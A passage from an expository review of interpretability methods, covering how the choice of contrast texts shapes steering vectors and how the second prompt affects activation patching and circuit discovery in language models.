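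Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583. In the two-number example, this sets the second number to zero. It works only if the researcher knows which direction to remove. Xenos and colleagues' method needs no topic labels and scored 0.543 with the unbalanced texts.

A vector can also capture the answer a model gives instead of the reasoning behind it. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a small model that never recognised contradictions. For example, it treated "Alice is married to Alice" as following from "Alice is married to Bob". They computed a vector from the difference between successful and failed cases. Applying it only to contradictions raised accuracy to 100%.

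But success on these problems nearly always meant answering "contradiction", so a vector that just made the model say that word would do equally well. Yuan and Vlachos therefore tested the vector on problems with valid conclusions, which the model already handled correctly. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now called many valid conclusions contradictions. They list balancing the successes and failures by label as one possible remedy. Their test is useful for any steering vector because it checks whether the vector changes answers that were already right.

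Even when answers are labelled correctly, the direction of a vector computed from them can depend on the choice of questions. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes vectors computed by subtracting activations for wrong answers from activations for correct ones. The measured direction reversed when the researchers switched from questions where the model favoured the correct answer to questions where it favoured the wrong one. A vector labelled "correct" may therefore partly represent the probability the model assigns to an answer.

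The texts without the feature matter too. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) kept the target prompts the same and changed only the contrasting ones. Its method builds vectors from internal features that are more common in the target prompts than in the contrasting ones. When Wikipedia articles replaced the original contrast texts, the reduction in toxicity went from 0.167 to 0.170, but the reduction in sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user's stated view) fell from 0.070 to zero.

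Saadatinia and colleagues explain that the sycophancy prompts were multiple-choice questions and the Wikipedia texts were not, so the method could not separate sycophancy from the format. The difference in format is probably not the whole explanation, because a new set of prompts from the same source also lowered the reduction to 0.014.

An unsuitable collection of texts can visibly damage the output. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports an attempt to make reviews more formal using features learned from news and government texts. The model repeated "president of the Senate" instead of writing formal reviews.

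### When different vectors have similar effects

The choice of texts can change a steering vector's direction without changing its average effect. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for 36 behaviours with seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or an answer. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no format clearly worked better than the others. With every format, about a third of the test cases moved in the wrong direction.

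Vectors that differ this much can still share the component that affects the target behaviour. For example, (1, 3.6, 0) and (1, 0, 3.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.07 but the same first number. If only that number affects the target behaviour, both vectors steer it equally well. However, they could have very different side effects, which a test of the target behaviour alone would not detect.

Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions. Researchers can check this before steering, but high agreement doesn't show that the pairs are balanced. If every pair gives (1, 0.6), the differences agree perfectly, but their average still contains the email difference. With balanced pairs, the average is correct, even though each difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.86 to it.

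The distance between positive and negative activations does not reliably predict steering quality either. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the two across 50 behaviours. Braun and colleagues did find that separation predicted success, but they measured it relative to the spread within each group. That measure accounts for overlap between the groups, which can make even a large distance of little use.

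### Choosing the second prompt in activation patching

Before steering a model, researchers may want to know which of its components produce a behaviour. Activation patching copies internal states between runs on two prompts to find out. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
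2. Run it on a second prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace one component's activations with those saved from the first run.

If the model answers "Rome" in the second run and "Paris" in the third, the replaced component carries information that affects the answer. The result depends on the second prompt, just as the measured effect of a sentence depends on the sentence that replaces it.

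Zhang and Nanda compared replacing the landmark's name with adding random noise to the numbers that represent it. When they added noise in the language model GPT-2 XL, the measured effect peaked in a group of layers around the sixteenth. When they replaced the name, that peak was barely noticeable. In another task, the two methods identified different attention heads as important.

The likely reason is that noise creates inputs unlike any the model saw in training. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", certain attention heads normally focus on "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", those heads divided their attention between the two names. They therefore recommend replacing words where possible. Their argument resembles the case for on-policy edits to reasoning.

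Which word to replace also matters. Changing the second "John" missed most of the three heads that copy the name into the answer, whereas changing the first "John" and "Mary" found all three with nearly every technique. In the base-16 problem, changing 66666 to 86666 makes the answer 20, because 8 takes four bits. Patching between those prompts should locate components that process the leading digit. Changing "base 16" to "base 8" makes the answer 15, and patching between those prompts should locate components that process the number of bits per digit.

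Later work treats the second prompt as part of the definition of the task. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) studied circuits, sets of connected components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. They concluded that the task a circuit must perform depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) therefore supplies fixed second prompts for every item. For multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses one kind of second prompt to change the correct answer's letter and another to change its content.

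Rewording both prompts can also change the result. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested whether a small model matched verbs to singular and plural subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost no connections with those for the other. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find one circuit that covers every wording of a task.

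Circuits with different connections may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models using common and rare words. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They did not vary the sentence template, so their result does not rule out separate mechanisms for the templates that Wu and colleagues used.

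*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) varied the second input to a model of protein sequences. The resulting circuits shared a core of components, and the choice of input affected their size more than their mechanism. To check whether this holds for a language task, a researcher can extract a circuit with each second prompt and test it on all the others.
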